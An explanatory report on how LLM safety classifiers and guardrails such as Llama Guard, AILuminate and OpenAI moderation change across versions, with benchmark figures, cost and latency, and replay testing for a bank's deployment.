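A grader that flagged nothing would have been 84.7% accurate, almost the same as Llama Guard. The estimate is rough because the group sampled evenly across models and categories instead of at random. Still, the benchmark probably missed many unsafe answers even within its own seven categories.

The group graded models relative to a reference model. To limit another kind of dependence, it excluded from that role any model that Meta had used to build Llama Guard. The taxonomy was harder to keep independent, because two of the paper's authors, Brian Fuller and Davide Testuggine, had also worked on Llama Guard. The paper then influenced Llama Guard in turn, since *Sensitive Content Classification in Social Media* (2024) credits the 11 categories of Llama Guard 2 to the MLCommons paper.

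When the classifier and the test share categories and guidelines, a low score is easier to interpret, because it suggests that the classifier failed to recognise listed harms rather than that the two taxonomies differ. A high score shows that the classifier recognises those harms, but the test doesn't measure whether it recognises others.

The bank could look for missing categories by collecting every conversation that led to a complaint or a correction by its staff and asking a reviewer to assign each one to a category. Conversations that fit no category would show where the list has gaps.

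## What changes when a taxonomy or a check is revised?

When the bank's reviewer finds complaints that fit no category, somebody has to change the list, the model or one of the checks. MLCommons, Meta and OpenAI have all revised their published categories. The revisions closed gaps, but they also changed what some existing categories prohibit and gave some old codes new meanings.

### How MLCommons went from 13 categories to 12

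MLCommons replaced its v0.5 benchmark with AILuminate v1.0, and Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, set out the new definitions. The count fell because of one merger. Elections became part of specialised advice, next to financial, medical and legal advice. The other 12 names survived, and all of them now have tests, compared with seven in v0.5. The definitions changed more than the names:

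| v0.5 category | What changed in v1.0 |
|---|---|
| Violent crimes | Now lists cruelty to animals, child abuse and hate-motivated violence |
| Non-violent crimes | Now lists hacking, threats and psychological abuse |
| Sex-related crimes | No longer lists prostitution or indecent exposure; adds bestiality |
| Child sexual exploitation | Little change |
| Indiscriminate weapons | Little change |
| Suicide and self-harm | No longer lists dangerous challenges and hoaxes |
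| Hate | Covers demeaning or dehumanising people; violence moved to violent crimes |
| Specialised advice | First tests; absorbs elections; allows advice with a disclaimer |
| Elections | Merged into specialised advice |
| Privacy, intellectual property, defamation | First tests |
| Sexual content | First tests; a company can switch it off |

These lists give examples, so content dropped from them in v1.0 isn't necessarily allowed. Some changes look like corrections. For instance, v0.5 listed non-sexual child abuse as a non-violent crime, while its notes put physical child abuse under violent crimes.

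Ghosh and colleagues define the merged category but don't explain the merger, which changed what the benchmark measures. Vidgen and colleagues had given election misinformation as an example of a heightened risk to society. Under v1.0, annotators ignore whether an answer about voting is true and check only for advice and a disclaimer. An answer with the wrong polling date passes if it includes a disclaimer, and a correct answer without one violates the standard. A false story about stolen ballots probably passes too, because it isn't advice. Annotators don't have to look up election dates under the new rule, which may be why the group could finally test the subject.

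The disclaimer rule also moves the category further from the bank's needs. "Put half your savings into gold, but check with a professional first" is acceptable under v1.0, but the bank wants to block it.

Specialised advice and sexual content are now "contextual" hazards, which a company can leave out if they don't apply to its product. A medical service might drop specialised advice because its licensed staff review every answer. Because the election tests were merged into that category, the service would drop them too, perhaps without meaning to.

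### Scores from two versions don't compare

An unchanged model can score differently on v0.5 and v1.0 because both the prompts and the grader changed. v0.5 had 43,090 prompts built from templates, while v1.0 has 24,000 that MLCommons commissioned from suppliers. In v0.5, Llama Guard judged only the answers and missed many unsafe ones. The v1.0 grader combines several models tuned to avoid such misses, but Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that it raises many false alarms as a result. MLCommons keeps the grader's exact make-up secret so that developers can't install the same models as a guardrail and get a perfect score.

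Vidgen and colleagues require anyone who publishes results from a superseded version to state that they are "obsolete and should not be used for safety assessment or decision making".

Grades can also shift within v1.0, because most of them are relative. The benchmark divides a model's share of violating answers by that of a reference system. The reference comes from the two best-scoring models that have fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. A ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 means a grade of "Good", and 1.5 up to 3 means "Fair". Suppose the bank's model gives violating answers to 2.5% of the prompts and the reference to 2%. The ratio is 1.25, so the model is Good. If better small models later bring the reference down to 1%, the ratio becomes 2.5 and the same model is only Fair. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time and see this as a way to raise standards.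 However, a bank that tracks the grade from year to year should also record the percentage.

### The list has been stable since 2025, but copies of it differ

Later releases extended the tests to more languages but did not change the categories. Version 1.1, released in February 2025, added French, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025). The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, refers readers of its v1.1 guide to the v1.0 paper for technical details. MLCommons still listed 12 categories in June 2026, by which time it had added Chinese.

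MLCommons has also drafted a separate jailbreak benchmark, which tests the same hazards with prompts that try to defeat a model's safety training. It says the draft keeps the AILuminate taxonomy. Because this draft is also numbered v0.5, "MLCommons v0.5" can mean either a 2024 list of 13 categories or a newer test with 12.

A version label is even less reliable in other companies' products. The *Hazard reference* from Akka, which makes software for building AI agents, lists 12 hazards under the heading "AILuminate v1.1". That is the right number, but the list has a separate Elections category and omits Sexual Content. Akka also extends defamation to organisations, while the MLCommons definition covers only living people. If the bank used Akka's tags to choose its tests and MLCommons' grades to choose its model, it could wrongly assume that the two covered the same harms unless it read both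 sets of definitions.

### When S9 stopped meaning hate

Meta's changes to Llama Guard affected software more directly, because other programs act on the codes the classifier returns. Llama Guard 2, from April 2024, replaced the six original categories, coded O1 to O6, with 11 based on the MLCommons list, coded S1 to S11. It split the Violence and Hate category in two, moved drugs and guns from their own categories into non-violent crime, and added categories for specialised advice, privacy and intellectual property.

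Meta left out two of the 13 MLCommons hazards, defamation and elections, because a classifier can't judge them without up-to-date facts. Three months later, Llama Guard 3 included both, although its model card still warned about the need for facts. It also gained Code Interpreter Abuse, which covers attempts to misuse the tool that runs code for a model. The codes from Meta's model cards line up like this:

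| Code | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|
| S1–S4 | Violent, non-violent and sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation | The same |
| S5 | Specialised Advice | Defamation |
| S6 | Privacy | Specialised Advice |
| S7 | Intellectual Property | Privacy |
| S8 | Indiscriminate Weapons | Intellectual Property |
| S9 | Hate | Indiscriminate Weapons |
| S10 | Suicide and Self-Harm | Hate |
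| S11 | Sexual Content | Suicide and Self-Harm |
| S12 | – | Sexual Content |
| S13 | – | Elections |
| S14 | – | Code Interpreter Abuse |

Meta inserted defamation at S5, which moved the next seven categories down by one. The other two additions went at the end and did not change any existing category's number. A company that blocked only S9 would have blocked hate before the upgrade and indiscriminate weapons after it.

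The result could be worse if the bank answers S10 messages with a helpline number and S11 messages with a curt refusal meant for sexual remarks. After the upgrade, a customer who sends racist abuse gets the helpline number, and a suicidal customer gets the curt refusal. The software reports no error, because every old code still exists. A staging test that checks only whether the verdict is "unsafe" would also pass.

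The earlier move from O codes to S codes was safer in this respect, because a rule written for O3 would match none of the new codes. Software that treats an unknown code as an error would stop at once, but software that ignores unknown codes would let the message through.

The bank can avoid the shift by saving a table of codes and names with each version of the model, translating each code into its name on arrival, and writing its rules for the names. Akka's tags work this way, with labels such as `ailuminate:hate`. But names don't protect against a change of definition. A rule for specialised advice would have kept working from v0.5 to v1.0 of the MLCommons list, even though the category grew to include elections.

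Llama Guard 4, released in April 2025, kept the 14 codes in the same order, so a bank that moved from version 3 would not have to change its rules.

### OpenAI's new categories

OpenAI's moderation service has always identified categories by name, so adding one never renumbers the others. The 2022 classifier had eight outputs. By 2023 OpenAI had added threatening harassment, self-harm intent and self-harm instructions, making 11. The model released in 2024 brought the total to 13 by adding "illicit", for advice on committing illicit acts such as shoplifting, and "illicit/violent", for similar content that involves violence or weapons.

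How these additions affect a customer depends on which part of the reply its software reads. OpenAI sets the overall flag if any category applies. A bank that blocks on this flag would gain coverage as soon as it moved to the new model, but it would also start blocking requests for shoplifting tips without having decided to. A bank whose code lists the 11 older categories by name would ignore the new ones until somebody edited the code, so its blocking would be more predictable but cover less.

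OpenAI's newer moderation model had higher recall than the older one in all 12 groups of rules in POLY-GUARD, Kang and colleagues' benchmark of published rules. The largest rise was in cybersecurity, from 0.4% to 46.9%, but recall reached only 9.1% in finance and rose from zero to 0.1% in code generation. Recall is the safer measure here because these models' false positive rates appear to contain a copying error. The illicit categories are a plausible cause of the improvement, but OpenAI also changed the underlying model, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

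### Did newer versions of Llama Guard catch more?

Kang and colleagues compared four versions of Llama Guard on Instagram's rules, which they chose partly because Meta's own risk categories match them well. The average F1 across 23 categories rose from 29.4 out of 100 for the first version to 60.5 for the fourth. F1 rose from 4.5 to 69.2 on misinformation, from 47.2 to 79.7 on cybersecurity, and from 15.1 to 44.0 on platform abuse.

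Hate speech did not follow the trend. It peaked at 77.7 in version 3 and fell to 73.4 in version 4. Scores for harassment and child sexual exploitation improved only modestly or went up and down. Kang and colleagues warn of "risk forgetting", in which a model gets better at new risks and worse at common ones. A drop of four points on machine-written test items is weak evidence by itself, but the results outside social media are much less even:

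| Source of the rules | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 (8B) | Version 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Messaging and posting platforms | 33.1 | 49.7 | 61.2 | 62.1 |
| GDPR | 16.1 | 64.4 | 32.7 | 6.0 |
| EU AI Act | 13.0 | 47.8 | 37.0 | 5.3 |
| Conduct codes, customer-facing companies | 17.3 | 52.1 | 26.8 | 39.9 |
| Finance | 23.7 | 64.6 | 49.6 | 58.5 |
| Code generation | 28.3 | 51.0 | 13.8 | 39.0 |
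| Cybersecurity | 61.9 | 88.0 | 81.6 | 83.5 |

Version 2 performed better than version 4 in nine of the benchmark's 12 groups. Version 4 performed better only in the three that cover social media, the subject closest to Meta's business.

Some of version 2's nine wins mean little. In finance, it had a recall of 82.8% and an F1 of 64.6, which imply a precision of about 53%. On a balanced test set, it must also have flagged roughly three quarters of the harmless requests, and flagging every request would have given a higher F1 of 66.7. Its lead in law has the same weakness.

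The GDPR result is harder to dismiss. Version 2 caught 60.2% of the violations, with an implied precision of about 69%, while version 4 caught 3.4%. In cybersecurity, version 2 caught 86.2% and version 4 caught 75.9%, both with a precision of around 90%. A company that upgraded from version 2 to version 4 could have lost real coverage in either area.

The category lists don't explain these losses. Versions 2, 3 and 4 all have a privacy category, yet the GDPR score fell each time. Version 3 was the first with a category for code interpreter abuse, but its score on code generation dropped from 51.0 to 13.8. The code items mostly concern insecure or biased programs, so the new category may not describe them. Versions 3 and 4 have identical lists, but between them the GDPR score fell by almost 27 points and the code score rose by 25. A customer can therefore learn very little from a fixed taxonomy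 about whether two versions will give the same verdicts.

### Why retraining can change any verdict

A classifier such as Llama Guard uses the same weights for every category, so training it on examples of defamation can also change how it judges hate and self-harm. Meta also started each version from a newer general-purpose model, which replaced what the classifier had learned about language before any safety training. Kang and colleagues' results don't show how much the shared weights and the newer starting models each contributed.

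A new version can raise the average score while missing harmful messages that the old version caught. Suppose the bank keeps a test set with 200 harmful messages. The old version catches 180 and the new one catches 184, which looks like a small improvement. But the new version may have gained 14 messages that the old one missed and lost 10 that it caught. If all 10 are about self-harm, the upgrade is bad for the bank. To find out, the bank has to save the old version's verdict on each message and compare it with the new one. Kang and colleagues similarly recommend that benchmarks report common and emerging risks separately.

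Replacing one check in a registry, like adding one, doesn't change the other checks' verdicts. An added check can only block more messages, but a replacement can also let through messages that the old check blocked.

Suppose the bank replaces its filter for investment advice and compares the old and new filters on saved messages. The new one flags 350 messages that the old one passed, and passes 250 that the old one flagged. Other checks already block 30 of the 350 and 20 of the 250, so the replacement newly blocks 320 messages and releases 230. A reviewer who reads those 550 messages sees every decision that changed, provided that no check rewrites text or asks the model for a new answer. If the bank instead retrained a single classifier and 550 decisions changed, they could concern any subject, including rare ones that the saved messages barely cover.

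Separate checks can also depend on the same model, since several validators in the Guardrails Hub use a general language model to make judgments. If the bank uses the same model for its politeness, topic and criticism checks and then upgrades it, all three change together. A registry that includes Llama Guard also still has the renumbering problem within that check.

### Who maintains the checks?

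The drawback of changing checks one at a time is that each has its own maintainer and release schedule. Meta published four main versions of Llama Guard between December 2023 and April 2025. If each of the bank's nine checks and their framework had a new release every three months, a hypothetical but ordinary rate, the bank would have 40 releases to consider in a year. Somebody would have to review them all to find the few that changed anything important.

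The bank can skip most of them by pinning versions, as long as the pinned version remains available. After the cutoff for Guardrails AI's private registry, an installation script that fetched a pinned validator from it would probably fail on a new server. Servers that already had the validator kept running it. A validator that relied on the project's hosted model servers, which had the same closing date, could still be installed and pinned, but it would have no server to send the text to. The bank could avoid both problems by keeping its own copies of the packages and running the models itself.

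The framework can also change what an existing configuration does, even if the maintainers of the individual checks change nothing. Upgrading to Guardrails AI 0.9 could drop validators from code that attached them in two calls, and upgrading to AISIX 1.0.0 could switch on forgotten rules. NVIDIA's second version of Colang, the language for NeMo's conversation scripts, isn't compatible with the first, so developers have to convert their old scripts before using it.

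Shared dependencies tie the checks' release schedules together again. If the bank's personal data detector needs version 1 of a software library and the new topic filter needs version 2, the two can't normally run in the same Python installation. The bank then has to postpone the filter, find another detector, or run one of them as a separate service, which needs its own settings and can fail on its own.

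Freezing every version and updating automatically both create security risks. A team that stayed on Guardrails AI 0.6.7 kept that version's installation flaw, while a team that always installed the newest release risked getting the malicious version 0.10.1. Waiting a few days before installing each routine release would have avoided the malicious version without leaving the older flaw in place for long.

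Some checks stop receiving updates. A check that sends text to Perspective will stop working when the service closes, and the failure should be obvious. Failures from an outdated pattern list are harder to notice. If the bank starts issuing account numbers in a new format, an old detector will still mask the old format but let the new one through. Its results on the saved test messages will stay the same across releases, so the tests won't reveal the problem until someone adds a message with a new account number.

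## How can fixed categories and added checks be combined, and what does it cost?

The bank can use a fixed-category classifier for self-harm, fraud and other general harms, and add separate checks for investment advice and competitors. Many vendors sell such combinations. Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails* (2026), a directory of 17 tools, includes Amazon's guardrails, which combine ready-made content filters with topics and words that the customer chooses. Cloudflare's firewall for AI applications detects unsafe topics and custom ones. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes a service with content filters, personal data detection and custom rules. A team can define these checks once and also apply them to an agent's tool calls, which AISIX's model-level rules don't cover.

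### Settings for each category

Cloudflare has separate settings for prompts and answers, so the bank could ignore Specialized Advice in prompts and block it in answers. Customers could then still ask about gold. Because the category also covers legal and medical advice, the bank might start with "flag" and read the logs for a few weeks before blocking anything.

These settings also determine what happens when the classifier is down. According to Cloudflare, the gateway blocks a request if it can't reach the classifier and at least one category is set to "block". If the customer only flags, the request goes through unchecked. A bank that blocks just one category would therefore refuse every message during an outage, including questions about opening hours. If staging only flags and production blocks, an outage test in staging would let through requests that production would block.

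Some models combine standard categories and custom rules in one classifier. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) describes a small model that labels prompts and responses and accepts an optional policy from the user. An earlier NVIDIA model also accepts custom policies and has a fast mode without reasoning, which the company recommends for standard categories. With a combined classifier, the bank runs one model instead of several, but adding a house rule to the prompt could change the verdicts on self-harm, as adding a category can in Llama Guard.

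A hosted copy may not last long, either. The *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* page on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, has listed no provider for the newer model since November 30, 2026, less than six months after its release. The bank could still run the downloadable weights itself.

### A fast classifier in front of a slow one

OpenAI considers its policy-reading model, Safety Reasoner, too slow and costly to run on all content, so it uses smaller, faster classifiers to select what Safety Reasoner assesses.

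Suppose the bank does the same. Its fast classifier has a low threshold and selects 98% of the harmful messages and 10% of the harmless ones. The slow model then flags 90% of the harmful messages it reads and 5% of the harmless ones. If the two models' errors are independent, a day looks like this:

| | Slow model reads everything | Slow model reads the selection |
|---|---:|---:|
| Messages it reads | 100,000 | 10,880 |
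| Harmful messages caught | 900 | 882 |
| Harmless messages blocked | 4,950 | 495 |
| Precision | 15% | 64% |

When any check in a registry can block a message on its own, false alarms add up. Here both models have to flag a message to block it, which reduces false alarms but makes misses add up. The real number of false alarms would probably be higher than 495, because the two models often flag the same harmless messages.

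A larger problem is that the fast classifier may not pass harmful messages to the slow model. Suppose it has only general hazard categories. It selects 98% of the 200 messages about general harms, but only 10% of the 800 that break a house rule, because most of these fall outside its categories. The slow model receives 276 harmful messages and catches about 248, for a total recall of 25%. Most questions about gold would not reach the slow model, even if its policy bans investment advice.

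The bank could fix this with a second selector, such as a list of financial words. This selector can be crude, because the slow model makes the final decision. To find out what the selectors miss, the bank could also send the slow model a random 1% of the messages that neither one picked. That would add fewer than 900 messages a day.

OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner asynchronously, so the user doesn't wait for the verdict but OpenAI can still intervene afterwards. This suits mistakes that the bank can correct. If the assistant recommends gold, the bank can send a correction a minute later, but it can't easily recall money that an assistant has transferred to a fraudster. A staging test also has to wait for the verdict, or it will count the message as passed.

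### Policies that a company can download

A policy-reading classifier can use policies that somebody else wrote, much as a registry user installs somebody else's check. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced a set of these in March. They cover six subjects:

- graphic violence
- graphic sexual content
- harmful body ideals and behaviours
- dangerous activities and challenges
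- romantic or violent roleplay
- age-restricted goods and services

OpenAI wrote these policies as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard and other reasoning models, with advice from outside organisations including Common Sense Media, which reviews media for families. Developers can use them to filter messages in real time or to analyse saved content. The policies are open source, so the bank could edit the one on age-restricted goods to cover its own products and use it for its teenage account holders.

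OpenAI calls the policies a starting point and encourages developers to adapt them. The policies don't include everything in OpenAI's internal policies. The announcement gives no error rates, so the bank would have to test each policy with the model it plans to use. It would also have to keep both the policy and the model fixed, because a different model may apply the same policy differently.

### Training a small classifier for one rule

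The bank could instead train a small classifier just for investment advice. It would normally need thousands of labelled examples, but Mazza and Levi, who work at the company Plurai, developed a way to generate them. Their method, BARRED, starts with a description of the rule and 10 to 30 unlabelled examples. Applied to the bank's rule, it would work as follows:

1. A language model lists the ways in which cases can differ, such as the product involved or whether the customer wants facts or an opinion. It then lists many possibilities for each.
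2. The software picks one possibility and a label at random. The model writes a borderline case to match and gives a reason for the label.
3. Another copy of the model, the "advocate", defends the label and never changes its position. Two "judges" assess the case over at most two rounds, and the software accepts it only if both agree with the label.
4. If they don't agree, the model rewrites the case in response to their objections. After a set number of failures, the software discards it.

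Mazza and Levi used GPT-5-mini for every role and generated 1,000 cases for each of four rules. Two rules came from DynaBench: a chatbot must redirect a user who repeats a message three times, and it must never disclose an employee's GPS location. The others required an AI agent's plan to follow its instructions and a classifier to recognise health advice. They trained small models on the cases and compared them with untrained ones. These are the accuracy scores on the human-curated test sets:

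| Model | Repetition | Location | Plan | Health advice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1-nano, untrained | 52% | 70% | 52% | 80% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, trained | 96% | 87% | 93% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, untrained | 48% | 53% | 50% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, trained | 93% | 85% | 92% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, trained | 92% | 80% | 87% | 79% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 89% | 77% | 87% | 75% |
| GPT-5-mini | 94% | 87% | 92% | 73% |

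Training on the synthetic cases greatly improved the two models that were also tested without it. Even the 3B model beat gpt-oss-safeguard-20b on three rules and tied with it on the fourth. Mazza and Levi also say the trained 14B model surpasses much larger general models, but the human-curated tests only partly support this. GPT-5-mini, which generated the training data, did slightly better than the 14B model on two rules and equally well on a third. With 112 to 200 items per test, the scores have margins of error of roughly four to seven points, so only the 12-point gap on health advice is clear.

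The method depended on the debate. In a separate comparison, accuracy on human-curated items was 85% with the debate, 58% without any verification, and 53% when a single model criticised and revised its own cases. Mazza and Levi suggest that a model without an opponent tends to reinforce its first judgment.

Health advice is the closest of the four to the bank's rule, because the subject is harmless and the hard part is deciding what counts as advice. The best model was wrong on 11% of those items. If it were also wrong on 11% of the bank's harmless messages, it would block almost 10,900 a day. The real figure should be much lower, since most customers ask about things like PINs and opening hours, but the bank would have to measure it.

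A classifier made this way has one fixed category, which the bank defined itself. The bank can add it to a registry alongside Llama Guard without affecting Llama Guard's verdicts. Changing the rule means generating new cases and retraining the classifier, so the method is better suited to a rule the bank expects to keep for a year than to one it revises every week.

### Policy reasoning without the written text

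Another approach keeps the policy in the prompt and speeds up the reasoning. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) first tested whether existing models use the rules they receive. They took content that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the policy, so the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard-8B switched to "safe" in only 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, switched in 64%, or 82% when it reasoned first.

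Changing the order of the rules, which shouldn't affect any verdict, lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%. A bank employee who sorts the house rules alphabetically could therefore change what the guardrail blocks.

Reasoning made Qwen3-4B less sensitive to order, but writing out the reasoning takes time. LPG replaces most of that text with *latent tokens*, which are lists of numbers that the model computes and reuses as input without turning them into words. Some represent what the user wants, and the rest which rules apply. The model then writes only a short verdict, such as "unsafe, policy 3".

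Li and colleagues trained LPG to imitate the internal state of a teacher model that writes out its reasoning. The most important part was matching the two models' internal states at the point where the verdict begins, and accuracy fell by nearly 20 points without it. They also varied the list of rules between training examples so that LPG couldn't rely on a rule's position.

With 10 latent tokens, the four-billion-parameter version of LPG averaged 84.5% accuracy and an F1 of 0.779 on benchmarks similar to its training data. It ran about 11 times faster than Qwen3-4B with reasoning when each model handled one item at a time. Ten latent tokens came close to the accuracy of full written reasoning, and using more than 20 helped little further.

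The bank's auditors would lose the written explanation but could still see which rule the model cited. A rule number that an auditor can check against the message may be almost as useful as the explanation, since a model's written reasoning can contain invented content.

### What do the checks add to the wait and the bill?

Llama Guard 3 typically adds about 500 milliseconds to each request on Cloudflare's gateway, and more for long messages. If the bank also had a topic filter that took 300 milliseconds, the two checks would add about 800 milliseconds if they ran one after the other, or about 500 if they ran at the same time.

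Checking a streamed answer can delay it by more than these figures. Suppose the assistant starts writing after half a second and finishes after eight. If the gateway holds back the answer until Llama Guard has checked all of it, the customer sees nothing for 8.5 seconds. Input checks cause less noticeable delay because they can run while the main model is working.

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* compares guardrails under common conditions. The firm worked in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of the models tested, but says it conducted the analysis independently. It measured accuracy on 7,232 prompts:

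- 1,699 from WildGuardTest, which has both synthetic and human-written prompts
- 5,083 from ToxicChat, about 7% of them toxic
- 450 from XSTest, 250 of them harmless

To measure speed, the firm timed 450 of these prompts, one at a time, after 20 warm-up requests. All the models except OpenAI's moderation service ran on B200-class graphics processors, which are powerful data-centre chips. The firm could reach OpenAI's service only through OpenAI's own servers, so that timing isn't directly comparable with the others.

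Artificial Analysis concludes that no guardrail is best for every product, and that speed and cost usually determine the choice between models that are already accurate enough. Its tests don't show which models are accurate enough for the bank's house rules, because it gave all the policy-reading models broad safety policies it had written itself. It lists user-supplied policies as a subject for future benchmarks.

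Timing one request at a time is also a simplification, though a reasonable one for the bank on an average day. The average number of requests in progress is

requests per second × seconds per request.

The bank's 100,000 daily messages come to about 1.2 per second. If each check takes half a second, fewer than one check is running at a time on average. If a payment outage brings in 20 messages per second, ten checks are running at once, and the bank must either add capacity or accept a longer wait.

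Decision models, a new group of products, may reduce these costs. TypeSafe AI released one called Jev in September 2026. Jev takes some text and a set of questions, and returns choices, scores or yes-or-no answers with probabilities. TypeSafe says Jev typically answers in 70 to 500 milliseconds, and that it charges $0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output (Witteveen, 2026, *Jev offers a cheaper way to make AI decisions*).

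Benchmark Heaven's *Jev-class models* (2026) tested Jev and 20 other systems on 534 decisions, sending one request at a time from a server in Germany. The decisions were general ones rather than moderation. The cost per 1,000 decisions gives a rough idea of what the bank would pay to ask one question about each of its daily messages:

| Model | Intelligence score | Cost per 1,000 decisions | Cost per 100,000 messages |
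|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Jev 1.13.0 | 90 | $0.040 | $4.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low reasoning | 97 | $0.242 | $24.20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 90 | $0.264 | $26.40 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 96 | $0.594 | $59.40 |

Asking nine separate questions about each message would cost between $36 and about $535 a day. Paying staff to review false alarms could cost the bank even more than the higher amount, so a cheap model that raises many more of them may not save money.

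Red Hat's engineers compared Jev with their company's own guardrails in October. *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026) uses safety performance, cost and latency as the points of comparison, and describes a tension between the flexibility of language-model judges and the reliability and portability of other guardrails. Portability matters for pinning because a bank that can run a guardrail on its own servers can keep it for as long as it likes.

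Thresholds for decision models need the same care as those for older classifiers. Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, warns that people often keep the default threshold of 0.50 without checking whether it works well for their task.

### Measuring predictability before a release

With any combination, the bank can measure how much a new version will change before customers encounter it. It should first fix every part in place, including the text of each policy, the order of the rules, whether reasoning is on, and the software that runs the models. Miyai (2026), in *Catching poor LLM performance and accuracy before deployment*, notes that vLLM, a popular program for running models, averages 64 code changes a day, and describes how Red Hat checks for regressions before releasing its own version.

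Testing on public datasets is a sensible next step. *Evaluating LLM guardrail configs locally with EvalHub* (Geada, 2026) describes running a guardrail configuration against large risk datasets on a developer's own machine. This can reveal a broken configuration, but not how the guardrail will affect the bank's customers.

The bank can replay its own traffic for that. It saves a random 10,000 messages, including ones that the old version blocked, and removes personal data without changing the format of details such as account numbers. If it also checks answers, it saves the original ones, because new answers would differ for reasons unrelated to the guardrail. It also saves any documents that the checks consulted, such as the fee schedule.

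Whatever kind of guardrail the bank has, it can first test whether staging behaves like production by sending the sample through the current version in both. The verdicts should match. If none of the 10,000 differ, the true rate of differences is probably below 0.03%, or 30 messages a day. When a random sample of n items contains no cases, 3/n is an approximate upper limit on the true rate, with 95% confidence.

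Next, the bank runs the new version on the sample and compares it with the old one. Suppose 300 verdicts change, which is 3%. The 95% margin of error for a share p in a random sample of n messages is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

or 1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97 / 10,000) = 0.33 percentage points. With 100,000 messages a day, the bank should expect about 3,000 changed verdicts, give or take 330. The margin would be wider if many of the messages came from the same conversations, or if customers' questions had changed since the bank saved them.

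The total doesn't show whether the changes are good or bad, so a reviewer sorts them by subject and direction:

| Subject | Newly blocked | Newly passed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Investment advice | 150 | 45 | 195 |
| Competitors | 30 | 12 | 42 |
| Fraud | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Self-harm | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Everything else | 29 | 4 | 33 |
| All subjects | 225 | 75 | 300 |

If the bank had compared only the number of blocked messages, it would have seen a net increase of 150 and missed half the changes. If it had meant to change only the investment filter, the other 105 changes would need an explanation. Some could be run-to-run variation, which the bank can estimate by running the old version twice.

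The four self-harm messages that now pass may be the most important result, although they are barely 1% of the changes. At that rate, about 40 such messages would pass each day, but with so few cases the true figure could be from about 10 to 100. The bank should read all four and then test the new version on several hundred more messages about self-harm. It should keep those results separate, because adding them to the random sample would distort the estimate for ordinary traffic.

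After the replay, the bank can run the new version alongside the old one on live traffic, logging what the new one would have done while the old one still makes every decision. This takes extra computing, though running it on a random tenth of the traffic would provide another 10,000 messages a day. The live run can reveal problems that the saved sample doesn't contain, such as timeouts at busy hours, unusually long documents or a new kind of fraud.

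A silent run can't show how customers will react. If the new filter blocks a question about savings accounts, the customer may rephrase it three times and then phone the bank. So the bank might release the new version to 1% of customers first and keep the old one ready to restore.
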